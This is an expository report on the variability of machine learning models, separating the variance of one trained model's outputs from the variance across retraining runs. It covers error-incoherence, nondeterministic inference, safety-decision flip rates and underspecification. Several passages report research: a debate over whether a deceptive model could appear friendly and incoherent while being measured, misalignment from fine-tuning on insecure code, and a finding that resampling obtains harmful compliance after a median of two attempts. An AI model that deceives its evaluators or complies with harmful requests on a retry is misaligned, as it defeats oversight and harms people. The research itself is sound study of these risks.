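# Predictable outputs and repeatable training: two kinds of variability in machine learning models

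## Two kinds of variability: one model's outputs and repeated training

The behaviour of machine learning models varies in two ways. A single trained model can give different outputs when a user repeats the same input. A developer who trains a model twice by the same method, changing only the random elements, can also get two models that behave differently. People use "predictable" to mean the absence of either kind of variability, which causes confusion because a model can give almost the same output every time even if retraining by the same method would produce a model that behaves differently.

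In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules equally well. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. The hierarchical rule, which is the correct one in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different questions for a sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The hierarchical rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the linear rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

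The researchers repeated the training from 50 random starting points. All the models scored 100% on test sentences like those in the training data. After training on a mixed set of data, the models whose behaviour had settled clustered at either 100% or 0% on sentences that tell the rules apart. Two models from different clusters give opposite answers on these sentences, even though each applies its rule every time and the same method produced both.

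Some of the models that Qin and colleagues trained kept swinging between the rules instead of settling on one. Results also depend on model size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) covers the same task and reports that most six-layer models reached 100% and some were at 0%, while three-layer models clustered around 70%.

### Recipes, runs and outputs

A *training recipe* is the architecture, data, objective and settings that the developer specifies for training. A *training run* is one execution of the recipe from start to finish, which produces one trained model. A *checkpoint* is that model's saved weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The *random seed* is the number that determines the random parts of a run, usually the starting weights and the order of the data. The grammar experiment used one recipe, 50 seeds and 50 runs for each mix of data.

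Large language models go through *pretraining*, a first, large training stage on general text, and then *post-training*, the later stages that shape how the model responds. Ten post-training runs from the same pretrained checkpoint can show only part of the variability of the full training process, because they don't include the variation that would come from repeating pretraining.

Input is *in-distribution* if it comes from the same source as the training data, and *out-of-distribution* otherwise. The unicorn sentence is out-of-distribution for Qin's models because none of their training questions separated the two rules. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a recipe underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well in-distribution but behave differently elsewhere.

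A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software around it usually draws one at random. The *sampling temperature* sets how random the draw is, with lower temperatures favouring the most probable tokens more strongly. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, so a fixed model produces the same output each time it is given the same input, apart from small numerical effects of the hardware.

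### Splitting the variance

Fix one input, x. Draw a run R at random from the recipe, then draw an output Y from the model that the run produced. If Y is a number (1 for yes and 0 for no will do), the law of total variance splits its variance into two parts:

Var(Y | x) = E[ Var(Y | R, x) ] + Var( E[Y | R, x] )

The left side is the variance of outputs when both the run and the output are random. The term E[Var(Y | R, x)] is the *within-model variance*, the variance of a fixed model's outputs on this input, averaged over runs. The term Var(E[Y | R, x]) is the *across-run variance*, the variance across runs of each model's average output on this input.

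The formula is standard probability theory, and researchers in several fields have rediscovered this use of it. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) applies it to networks with uncertain weights. It calls the part that remains when the weights are fixed "aleatoric" uncertainty and the part that comes from the weights "epistemic". *A Tale of Two Variances* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to repeated training runs, with an evaluation score as Y.

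Zhan and colleagues drew a new training set for each repetition, so their across-run term includes variation from the choice of training data. In this report, a recipe keeps the data fixed and changes only the seed, which will generally give a smaller figure.

The other is that x is a single input. Agreement on an average score is a much weaker condition than agreement on each input. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with two fine-tuned models that both reach 60% accuracy but agree on only 20% of their predictions, the lowest overlap possible at that accuracy. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which studies agents in small grid worlds, has one term for how seeds differ in overall performance and another for how they differ in performance on particular maps.

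"Variance" can refer to either kind of variability, so a reader who sees "low variance" in a paper has to check which kind was measured. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) compute variance over the repeated outputs of a fixed model. They use it to define error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency. They note that the classical literature computes variance over retraining instead.

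### Three recipes with the same pooled rate

Suppose a developer trains many models with the same recipe, asks them all the same yes/no question, and finds that 50% of the pooled answers are yes. At least three quite different situations could produce this result.

- (a) Every run gives yes half the time.
- (b) Half the runs always give yes and the other half never do.
- (c) Half the runs give yes 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time.

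If a model outputs yes with probability p and no otherwise, its output has variance p(1 − p). In case (a), each model has variance 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the across-run variance is 0 because the runs do not differ. In case (b), each model has variance 0, and the models' averages are 1 and 0, each 0.5 from the overall mean, so the across-run variance is 0.5² = 0.25. In case (c), each model has variance 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the averages are each 0.4 from the overall mean, so the across-run variance is 0.4² = 0.16.

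| Case | Within-model variance | Across-run variance | Within-model entropy (bits) | Entropy from not knowing the run (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) all runs at 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (b) runs at 100% or 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| (c) runs at 90% or 10% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The total is 0.25 in every row because it depends only on the pooled rate p̄, the average of p, which is 0.5 throughout. The within-model term is the average of p − p², and the across-run term is the average of p² minus p̄². Adding them cancels the p² parts and leaves p̄(1 − p̄). *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) makes the same point about experiments that record one yes/no outcome per seed: the variance of the outcomes is the same however widely the underlying probabilities spread.

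So pooled answers, however many there are, can't distinguish the three cases if nobody records which run each answer came from, or if each run supplies only one. Pairs of answers from the same run are enough to tell the cases apart, because the two answers agree 50% of the time in case (a), always in case (b) and 82% of the time in case (c) (0.9² + 0.1²). Two answers from independently drawn runs agree 50% of the time in all three cases.

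Greedy decoding can make each model's outputs repeatable while making the training recipe less so. If the models in case (c) answer with a single token and the developer switches from sampling to greedy decoding, a model that gave yes 90% of the time will always give it, and a model that gave yes 10% of the time never will. This turns case (c) into case (b). The within-model variance drops from 0.09 to 0, and the across-run variance rises from 0.16 to 0.25. Even models that give yes 51% and 49% of the time, which are almost indistinguishable under sampling, always give opposite answers under greedy decoding.

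### The same split in bits

Variance suits numbers. Most outputs of a language model are words, and for those it is more natural to use entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a probability distribution is. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy and a certain outcome has 0. Depeweg and colleagues gave this version too:

H(Y | x) = E[ H(Y | R, x) ] + I(Y; R | x)

The left side is the entropy of the pooled outputs. The term E[H(Y | R, x)] is the entropy of one model's outputs, averaged over runs. The remainder, I(Y; R | x), is the *mutual information* between the output and the run, which measures how much an observer would learn about the output by finding out which run produced the model. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes how to estimate it from a set of trained models by pooling their predicted probabilities, taking the entropy of the pooled distribution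 and subtracting the models' average entropy.

In case (c), the pooled answers are split evenly between two options, so the total entropy is 1 bit. A model at 90% or 10% has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The other 0.53 bits come from not knowing which training run produced the model.

The variance and entropy versions divide the total in different proportions. In case (c), the across-run share is 64% of the variance and 53% of the entropy, so anyone claiming that "most" of the variability comes from training should say which measure they used. Entropy can also reflect some disagreements that variance cannot. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) describes two models whose predictions have the same mean and variance but favour entirely different values. The across-run variance is then zero, but the mutual information is positive.

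### The four combinations

The two kinds of variability constrain each other little, and all four combinations of low and high can occur. Two of them appeared in a single set of speech recognition models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted one speech model with six different seeds and used greedy decoding throughout, which keeps the variability of each model's outputs low. The six models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings of the same kind as the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of speech.

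The reverse combination, in which each model's outputs vary a lot but separately trained models hardly differ, is common in image generation. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture, so new noise gives a new picture. Yet *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that separately trained diffusion models, even ones with different architectures, turn the same noise into similar pictures. Language models pass through a comparable state early in training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares models trained with five different seeds at many points in training. By about step 256, the models had learned little more than word frequencies, so their predictions were spread over many words, and the models had become much more alike. They then diverged as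 they began to use context.

| Within one model | Across runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Ginjala and colleagues' six speech models, with greedy decoding, on recordings of the training kind |
| Low | High | The same six models on Common Voice |
| High | Low | Diffusion models: new noise gives a new picture, but separate runs turn the same noise into similar pictures |
| High | High | Case (c) with sampling: every model wavers, and half the runs lean the other way |

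Real examples of the high–high combination are harder to identify, since that takes many answers from many runs. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) has a plausible one. It compares models fine-tuned on insecure code with models fine-tuned on secure code, at two seeds each. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the gap in alignment score was 1.34 points at one seed, which was not statistically significant (p = .205), and 2.29 points at the other (p = .010). With only two seeds, though, it is hard to tell whether the gaps differ because of the runs or because of scatter in the scores.

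Which combination applies also depends on what one measures. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained 25 image generators by one recipe and scored each on ten separate sets of generated pictures. Their score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the statistics of 50,000 generated pictures with those of real ones. Its standard deviation was 0.137 between sets from the same network and 0.438 between networks. Differences between training runs therefore account for about nine tenths of the variance in FID, even though individual pictures from this kind of model vary mostly with the noise. Averaging over 50,000 pictures removes most of the effect of the noise but preserves small systematic differences between the trained networks.

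### What samples from one checkpoint can estimate

In case (b), asking a single checkpoint the same question a thousand times yields a thousand identical answers and an estimated variance of zero. That estimate is correct for the within-model term but doesn't measure the across-run term, which is as large as it can be. Taking more samples from the same checkpoint doesn't change this. Dufour and colleagues calculate that, for their image generators, ten times as many samplings of one network would shrink the sampling jitter by a factor of about 3.2 but leave the spread between networks unchanged. Strictly, one checkpoint doesn't even give the whole within-model term, because that term is an average over runs.

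The omission may be harmless for a user who will only ever run that one checkpoint. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, distinguish between a model as a fixed product and a model as one output of a random process that would give a different model if repeated. They consider both views legitimate, which seems right provided the claim matches the view. When a developer ships a single model and evaluates it as a product, the across-model term is zero by construction. A claim about a training method, or about the next model it will produce, needs the across-model term.

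Error bars on test scores usually leave out the variation between training runs. The common procedure resamples the test questions, which, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes, holds the trained models fixed and so cannot show how a result would change if the models were retrained. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the sampling error from a benchmark of 1,000 questions was ±3.4 percentage points. Retraining with only the seed changed produced roughly twice as much variation under greedy decoding.

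The obvious remedy is to train the model several times with different seeds, but *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes this as too expensive for large language models. It proposes measuring the spread of scores over the last few checkpoints saved during one run instead. This spread shows how much a model is still changing as training ends. It would have missed the split in the grammar experiment, because the settled runs had stopped changing, some at 100% and others at 0%.

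## How to measure the predictability of one trained model

Estimating a checkpoint's within-model variance takes relatively little compute because it requires no retraining. An evaluator gives the model the same input many times and examines how much the answers differ. The hard part is deciding what counts as the same input and what counts as a different answer. Consistency is also easy to mistake for correctness, which needs a separate measurement.

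### Inputs, randomness and repeated draws

The evaluator starts by fixing the checkpoint and a list of inputs. For a language model, an input is all the text the model receives, including the developer's standing instructions and any worked examples that come before the question. The list should resemble the inputs that the claim of predictability covers, because a model can be predictable on exam questions but erratic on borderline requests.

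The next decision is which sources of randomness to count. Token sampling nearly always counts. Whether to count variation in prompt wording and worked examples depends on how the model is used. A company that sends every query through one fixed template has no reason to count it, but wording matters for a chatbot, whose users phrase the same request in many ways. The choice can change the result completely. Suppose a model always answers A when given half of the possible sets of worked examples and always answers B when given the other half. Its answers don't vary if the set is fixed, but they split evenly between A and B if a set is chosen at random each time.

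The evaluator then draws repeated outputs for each question, using the temperature and other settings of the intended use. Thirty draws per question is reasonable for an average over many questions but too few to judge a single question reliably. If a model gives an unusual answer 1% of the time, 30 draws have only a 26% chance of including it. Even if all 30 answers are identical, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of different answers is 9.5%.

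In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues used at least 30 samples per question. For multiple-choice questions, they drew ten random sets of worked examples and sampled three answers with each set, so their variance includes the effect of the examples as well as token sampling. They checked whether 30 samples were enough by taking 100 per question from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The averages over all questions stabilized after about 30 samples, but the estimates for individual questions may not have.

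### Agreement, variance and entropy

For each input, the evaluator can now compute consistency as the probability that two independent answers agree. If the model picks option c with probability p_c, this probability is Σ p_c². When answers split 90–10 between two options, it is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, the 82% in case (c) above.

Each answer can be written as a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The variance of the answers is then the sum of the variances of the entries. It equals 1 − Σ p_c², which is also the probability that two answers differ. For the 90–10 model it is 0.18. The earlier yes/no example gave 0.09 for the same split because it used one number per answer, while this sum counts both options. The output entropy is −Σ p_c log₂ p_c.

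Some studies instead report a *flip rate*, the share of inputs on which at least one answer differs from the rest. It is easy to understand, but it rises with the number of draws. An input whose answers split 90–10 flips in 41% of sets of five draws and in 88% of sets of 20. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of draws are therefore not comparable. The agreement between pairs of answers avoids this problem because its expected value is the same for any number of draws.

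Long answers need an extra step because two essays almost never match word for word. The evaluator can sort the answers into categories, often with a second language model as the judge, whose own inconsistency then affects the result. The evaluator can also convert each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and measure how far the vectors spread around their average, as Hägele's team did for open-ended safety questions, but harmless differences in phrasing may also move the vectors.

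### Separating consistency from correctness

None of these figures depends on which answer is right. Error-incoherence, the share of a fixed model's error that comes from inconsistency, brings correctness in. Let y be the correct answer written as a list of 1s and 0s, f the model's answer on one draw, and f̄ the average of its answers over many draws. The squared-error version, known as the Brier score, splits as follows:

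E‖f − y‖² = ‖f̄ − y‖² + E‖f − f̄‖²

The left side is the error. The first term on the right is the squared bias (just "bias" from here on), which measures how far the average answer is from the correct one. The second term is the variance. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error.

Suppose a question has four options, A is correct, and a model picks B 90% of the time and A 10% of the time. A wrong answer differs from the correct one, (1, 0, 0, 0), in two entries, so its squared error is 2, while a right answer's is 0. The average squared error is 0.9 × 2 = 1.80. The model's average answer is (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0), so the bias is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. The remaining 0.18 is variance, and error-incoherence is 0.18 / 1.80 = 0.10.

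On a second question, the model picks each option 25% of the time. It is wrong 75% of the time, so the error is 1.50. The bias is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, the variance is also 0.75, and error-incoherence is 0.50. The table adds two more cases.

| Answers given (A is correct) | Two answers agree | Entropy (bits) | Error | Bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B always | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
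| B 90%, A 10% | 0.82 | 0.47 | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Each option 25% | 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The model in the first row is perfectly predictable and always wrong. The second and fourth rows have the same agreement, entropy and variance, although one model is nearly always wrong and the other nearly always right. The nearly correct model has the highest error-incoherence in the table because its few errors are departures from its usual answer. When a model's errors are all the same wrong answer, error-incoherence equals the probability of the right answer. Error-incoherence describes the composition of the error, not its size, so it has to be read alongside the total error.

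To summarize many questions, we can either divide their total variance by their total error or average the ratios for each question. For the two worked questions, the first method gives 0.93/3.30 = 0.28 and the second gives 0.30. The results can differ much more when some questions have very little error.

### The Hot Mess study

Hägele's team applied this measure to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models. The team describes these as frontier models at the time of the research, in summer 2025, but newer models have since superseded them.

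The tasks were GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), SWE-bench Verified (500 software repair tasks) and a set of safety questions, some about being switched off. On GPQA and MMLU, the researchers asked the frontier models for the probability that each option was correct, so a model that gave the same probabilities on every draw would have no variance, even if it spread them over several options. On SWE-bench, they ran every task 30 times and recorded which of its tests passed. The main plots use a version of error-incoherence based on KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The Brier version shows the same pattern.

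The most robust finding is that error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer. This held across questions, but harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, separating those with more reasoning than the median from those with less. The two groups had similar accuracy on GPQA, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence. The same comparison on SWE-bench, using the number of actions instead of the amount of reasoning, gave a similar result. However, raising the reasoning budget in the models' settings slightly lowered error-incoherence on GPQA for every model except Sonnet 4.

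The results on model size are mixed. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long Qwen3 32B reasoned about them and compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easy groups but higher on the hardest group. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error there. Error-incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions also trended upwards with size for Google's Gemma 3 models, but not for Meta's Llama 3 models.

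In a separate experiment, the team trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, so larger models had higher error-incoherence. The models used greedy decoding from 4,096 starting points, so the variance must come from the starting points and not from repeated draws on one input. It is therefore a different quantity from the variance on GPQA.

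The team also tested averaging by collecting 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaging them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and the bias did not change, as theory predicts.

All of this concerns fixed models. In their abstract, Hägele and colleagues say they measure incoherence "over test-time randomness", meaning the randomness from using a trained model. They did not retrain Sonnet 4 or o4-mini, so their results don't measure across-run variance. Keeping the model fixed also affects what "bias" means. A checkpoint that always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0, so all of its error counts as bias. But if the training recipe behaves like case (b) above, half of all retrained models would always be right, and the "bias" would come from chance in one training run.

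### Objections to the study and the replies

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) largely accepts the result on task length but objects to the name of the measure and to the conclusions about future AI. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is a confused one. RobertM gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which is hardly ever wrong but has an error-incoherence of 99.9%.

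Members of the research team replied in the comments. In one reply to RobertM, they accepted that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In another, they defended the idea behind the term, arguing that if a powerful model's errors are mostly variance, any unintended goal it pursues is less likely to be the same across instances. The team revised its blog post, and the paper now uses "error-incoherence" where its abstract for the ICLR conference uses "incoherence".

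The results on model size caused less disagreement than the tone of the exchange suggests. RobertM calls them mixed at best and points out that larger Gemma 3 models are less incoherent on four of the five groups of questions. The team calls the relationship between size and incoherence "inconsistent" in its revised blog post. Neither description supports a general claim that larger models are less predictable.

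The measure's implications for dangerous systems are harder to settle. David Johnston, whose comments led RobertM to edit the post, argues that a capable system with the wrong goal should fail consistently, so errors dominated by variance are some evidence against that kind of failure. RobertM answers that a deceptive model could look friendly and incoherent while people are measuring it. The benchmark results can't show who is right, because none of the tested models is known to be deceptive.

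*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) disputes the cause of the reasoning-length result, suggesting that the questions may be responsible rather than the models. A short argument may justify only one or two of the options, while a longer one can make more of them look plausible. Longer attempts would then spread over more answers no matter which model wrote them. The comparison within questions doesn't rule this out. The correlation still stands, which is enough for someone who only wants to know when a model's answers are least repeatable.

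A commenter under RobertM's post called the length result trivial, arguing that models make more mistakes on harder tasks. But when there is only one wrong answer a model might give, error-incoherence falls as the chance of the right answer falls, so extra mistakes alone would not produce the increase.

Another commenter objects that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, so the measure would count perfect play as incoherent. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) argues that the single score combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and fixes. Both objections are good reasons to read some of the answers before treating high variance as a fault.

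### Temperature zero and repeatable servers

Low variance at temperature zero results largely from greedy decoding, so it is poor evidence of how much the same checkpoint's outputs will vary at temperature 1.

A fixed sampling seed can mislead in the same way. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of SGLang, a program for running language models, in which each request can include a seed that makes its output repeatable even above temperature zero. An evaluator who sent the same prompt and seed 30 times would get the same output each time and estimate a variance of zero, even though the model's probabilities over answers had not changed.

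Real servers can give different outputs for the same prompt at temperature zero. Thinking Machines investigated why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). The company requested 1,000 completions of one prompt from Qwen3-235B at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, according to *The Unseen Variable*, a summary of the work.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the study found that the differences arise because the batch size varies with the load and affects the order of the arithmetic (quoted in Willison, 2025). People usually blame the unpredictable order in which parallel calculations finish, which the study found was not the main cause, according to a summary on OpenAI's community forum. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical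 difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text then continues from a different word.

Thinking Machines wrote replacement routines whose results do not depend on batch size. With these routines, all 1,000 completions were identical. LMSYS reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for its own version of the routines, compared with 61.5% in the Thinking Machines post.

### How often safety decisions flip

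*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025; revised October 2026) measured how often models respond inconsistently to the same harmful request. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. The seeds affected only token sampling, so each model was a single trained checkpoint. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

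The headline result is that 18–28% of requests received more than one label, depending on the model. That figure pools 20 responses across all four temperatures. The flip rates for five draws at a single temperature are a better measure of resampling:

| Model | Requests that flip at temperature 0 | Requests that flip at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
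| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Average | 7.8% | 19.4% |

The flips at temperature zero come partly from the server and partly from the judge. For Qwen 2.5, the five greedy responses were identical for only 17.6% of requests, but most of the variation in wording did not change the label. The judge also gave mixed labels to some sets of five identical responses, which accounts for at least 9 of that model's 81 flips. An evaluator can check any judge for this by giving it the same response several times.

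The flip rate also depends on the choice of labels. In the pooled data, the average across the four models was 24.9% with three labels. It fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial help as compliance and to 11.4% when he counted it as refusal. There are also large differences between kinds of request that an average doesn't show. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a different judge, the most common label covered an average of 57% of responses to requests about copyrighted material, compared with 99% for requests about self-harm.

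Larsen's stability index is the share of responses that carry the most common label, so a model that complied with every harmful request would get a perfect score. A stable majority of refusals can also be misleading, because a user can ask again. In 454 pairings of a request with a model, at least one of the 20 responses complied. For these pairings, Larsen calculates that the median expected number of attempts before the first compliant response is two.

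## Why equal test loss leaves behaviour on new inputs open

Two training runs of the same recipe can produce models that have the same loss (the average error that training minimizes) and the same test score but behave differently on new kinds of input. A model with only two weights is enough to show how this happens.

### A model with two equal features

The model takes two numbers, a and b, and outputs w₁a + w₂b. Training adjusts the weights w₁ and w₂. Suppose that a and b are equal in every training example and that the correct output is their shared value. For an input (a, a) the model outputs (w₁ + w₂)a, which is exactly right whenever the weights sum to 1. Weights of 1 and 0 satisfy this, and so do 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2. The squared-error loss is

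L = ½ (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² E[a²]

and it is zero everywhere on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1.

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Here both slopes equal (w₁ + w₂ − 1) E[a²]. Every step therefore changes both weights by the same amount, so w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value throughout training.

Suppose one run starts with weights (0.5, −0.3). Their sum has to rise from 0.2 to 1, so each weight gains 0.4 and the run ends at (0.9, 0.1). A second run starts at (−0.2, 0.6), where the sum is 0.4, so each weight gains 0.3 and the run ends at (0.1, 0.9). The two models agree on every input of the kind used in training, but on the input (1, 0) the first outputs 0.9 and the second outputs 0.1. Both models are deterministic, so the within-model variance is zero on every input, including (1, 0).

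The across-run variance has a simple formula. Write d for the difference w₁ − w₂. When the weights sum to 1, the output is

(a + b)/2 + d(a − b)/2

The first part is the same in every run and only d differs, so the variance across runs on the input (a, b) is Var(d)(a − b)²/4. This variance is zero when the features are equal and grows with the square of the gap between them.

More training examples of the same kind would not reduce this variance, because they also have equal features. Longer training wouldn't help either, since the loss is already zero, and both models would get a perfect score on a larger test set of the same kind. But one training example with unequal features would determine the weights. If the correct output for the input (1, 0) is 1, adding that example leaves (1, 0) as the only pair of weights with zero loss.

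Nearly equal features are common in genetics. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants, and some variants occur together so often that the data barely distinguish their effects. Researchers usually sort such variants into groups and keep one from each. D'Amour and colleagues found 129 groups associated with pressure inside the eye and built 1,000 models that differed in which variant represented each group. The models performed about equally well on British people outside the training set. Their performance varied far more on people of other ancestries, and a model's rank in one population was only weakly correlated with its rank in the other (0.135). The researchers varied the choice of features, not the seed, so the experiment shows the ambiguity in the data but doesn't measure across-run variance.

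### Underspecification and structural failure

The formal definition of underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues give describes the same situation in general terms. Let F be the set of functions that the architecture can represent. For each function f in F, the expected loss on the training distribution P is

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

where ℓ is the loss on one example. F* is the set of functions whose expected loss is close to the lowest possible. A recipe is underspecified if it could return many different members of F*. In the two-weight model, F* is the line of weights that sum to 1. Underspecification causes trouble when the members of F* behave differently on other distributions. F* may contain a model with the right behaviour, but a recipe that selects only for low loss on P has no reason to return that one.

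D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from structural failure, in which the lowest loss on the training distribution requires the wrong behaviour. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information the photograph doesn't contain, so a model with the lowest possible loss has to use the ink. Every well-trained run will share the flaw and perform badly on photographs without marks.

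The two-weight model can fail structurally too. Suppose the correct output always equals b in training, while a varies independently. Only the weights (0, 1) give zero loss, so every run learns them. If the correct output follows a when people use the model, every run fails in the same way, and the variance across runs is zero.

Correcting a structural failure lowers a model's ordinary test score, whereas a recipe that is merely underspecified can produce a better-behaved model without lowering that score. One way to test which kind of failure it is is to remove the suspect information and retrain. D'Amour and colleagues tried this with a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records, including the time of day, which partly reflects hospital routine. A model without the timestamp scored 36.8 on the team's accuracy measure, compared with 34.6 to 36.6 for 15 models that had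 it. The timestamp was therefore unnecessary for that level of accuracy, although the researchers call the result preliminary and could still recover the time of day from the retrained model with 85% accuracy.

The models that did use the timestamp relied on hospital routine to different degrees. The researchers altered the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant, then compared two models that differed only in seed. When the researchers moved early-morning records to the afternoon, one model changed 1,400 predictions from "at risk" to "not at risk" and the other changed 1,206. Only 423 of these changes were common to both models.

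A failure that isn't structural can still appear in every run if all the runs start from the same weights, which the developer may have chosen for convenience. If every run of the original two-weight model starts at (0, 0), every run ends at (0.5, 0.5) and outputs 0.5 for the input (1, 0). If the correct output is 1, every run is wrong, even though the weights (1, 0) would have fitted the training data just as well.

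### Two epidemics with the same early growth

Underspecification doesn't require a neural network, or even a model that is wrong about the world. D'Amour and colleagues demonstrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. In a population of N people, S are susceptible and I are infected. The transmission rate is β, and an infected person stays infectious for D days on average:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

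Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes dI/dt = (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. We can estimate this rate from early case counts, but not β and D separately.

If β is 0.2 and D is 10 days, the growth rate is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 a day. If β is 0.6 and D is 2 days, the growth rate is 0.6 − 0.5, which is also 0.1 a day. The two versions produce almost the same curve while few people have caught the disease.

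Infections peak when new cases and recoveries balance, which happens when S/N falls to 1/(βD). In the first version, βD is 2, so the epidemic keeps growing until half the population has caught the disease. In the second, βD is 1.2, and growth stops when 17% have caught it. To find how many people are infected at the peak, divide the second equation by the first and integrate from a start at which almost everyone is susceptible:

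I/N = 1 − S/N + ln(S/N)/(βD)

Substituting S/N = 1/(βD) gives a peak of 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD).

| Transmission rate | Infectious days | Early growth per day | Infected at the peak | Infected in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 | 15% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.5% | 31% |

A fit to the early data can return either of these two epidemics, though a hospital planner would prepare very differently for them. D'Amour and colleagues generated case counts from the model itself, so the equations were exactly right, and fitted β and D by gradient descent. The fitted values depended on the starting value of D, and the predicted peaks could differ by orders of magnitude.

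When the researchers changed the distribution from which they drew the starting value of D, the distribution of forecasts also changed. The spread across runs therefore depends both on which possibilities the data leave open and on which of those the recipe tends to produce, so it doesn't directly measure how uncertain anyone should be about the epidemic. A narrow range of starting values would give forecasts that agree closely and might all be wrong. Epidemiologists deal with the ambiguity by using other evidence, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus, which constrain D, and surveys of how often people meet, which constrain β.

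### Networks with random features

The two-weight model has one direction that the data leave open. Large networks can have a great many, because they often have more weights than training examples. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network for which they could calculate the consequences:

f(x) = θᵀσ(Wx)

The matrix W turns the input x into random features, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. W takes random values at the start and never changes, so it plays the role of the seed. Training adjusts only θ, the weights that combine the features. When there are more features than training examples, many values of θ fit the training data perfectly. The analysis uses the smallest of these, which is the one gradient descent finds if θ starts at zero.

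The calculation applies as the numbers of features, examples and input dimensions all become large in fixed proportion to one another. In that limit, nearly every choice of W gives the same error on new data of the training kind. But two networks with independent choices of W make different errors. If e₁ and e₂ are the errors of the two networks on one input and L is their shared mean squared error, the average squared difference between their outputs is

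E[(e₁ − e₂)²] = 2L − 2E[e₁e₂]

For a wide range of large networks, the calculated difference is not far from 2L. The term E[e₁e₂] must then be close to zero, so the networks' errors are equal in average size but almost unrelated.

In the two-weight model, every run gave the same output on every training-type input. Here the runs share only an average, even in-distribution.

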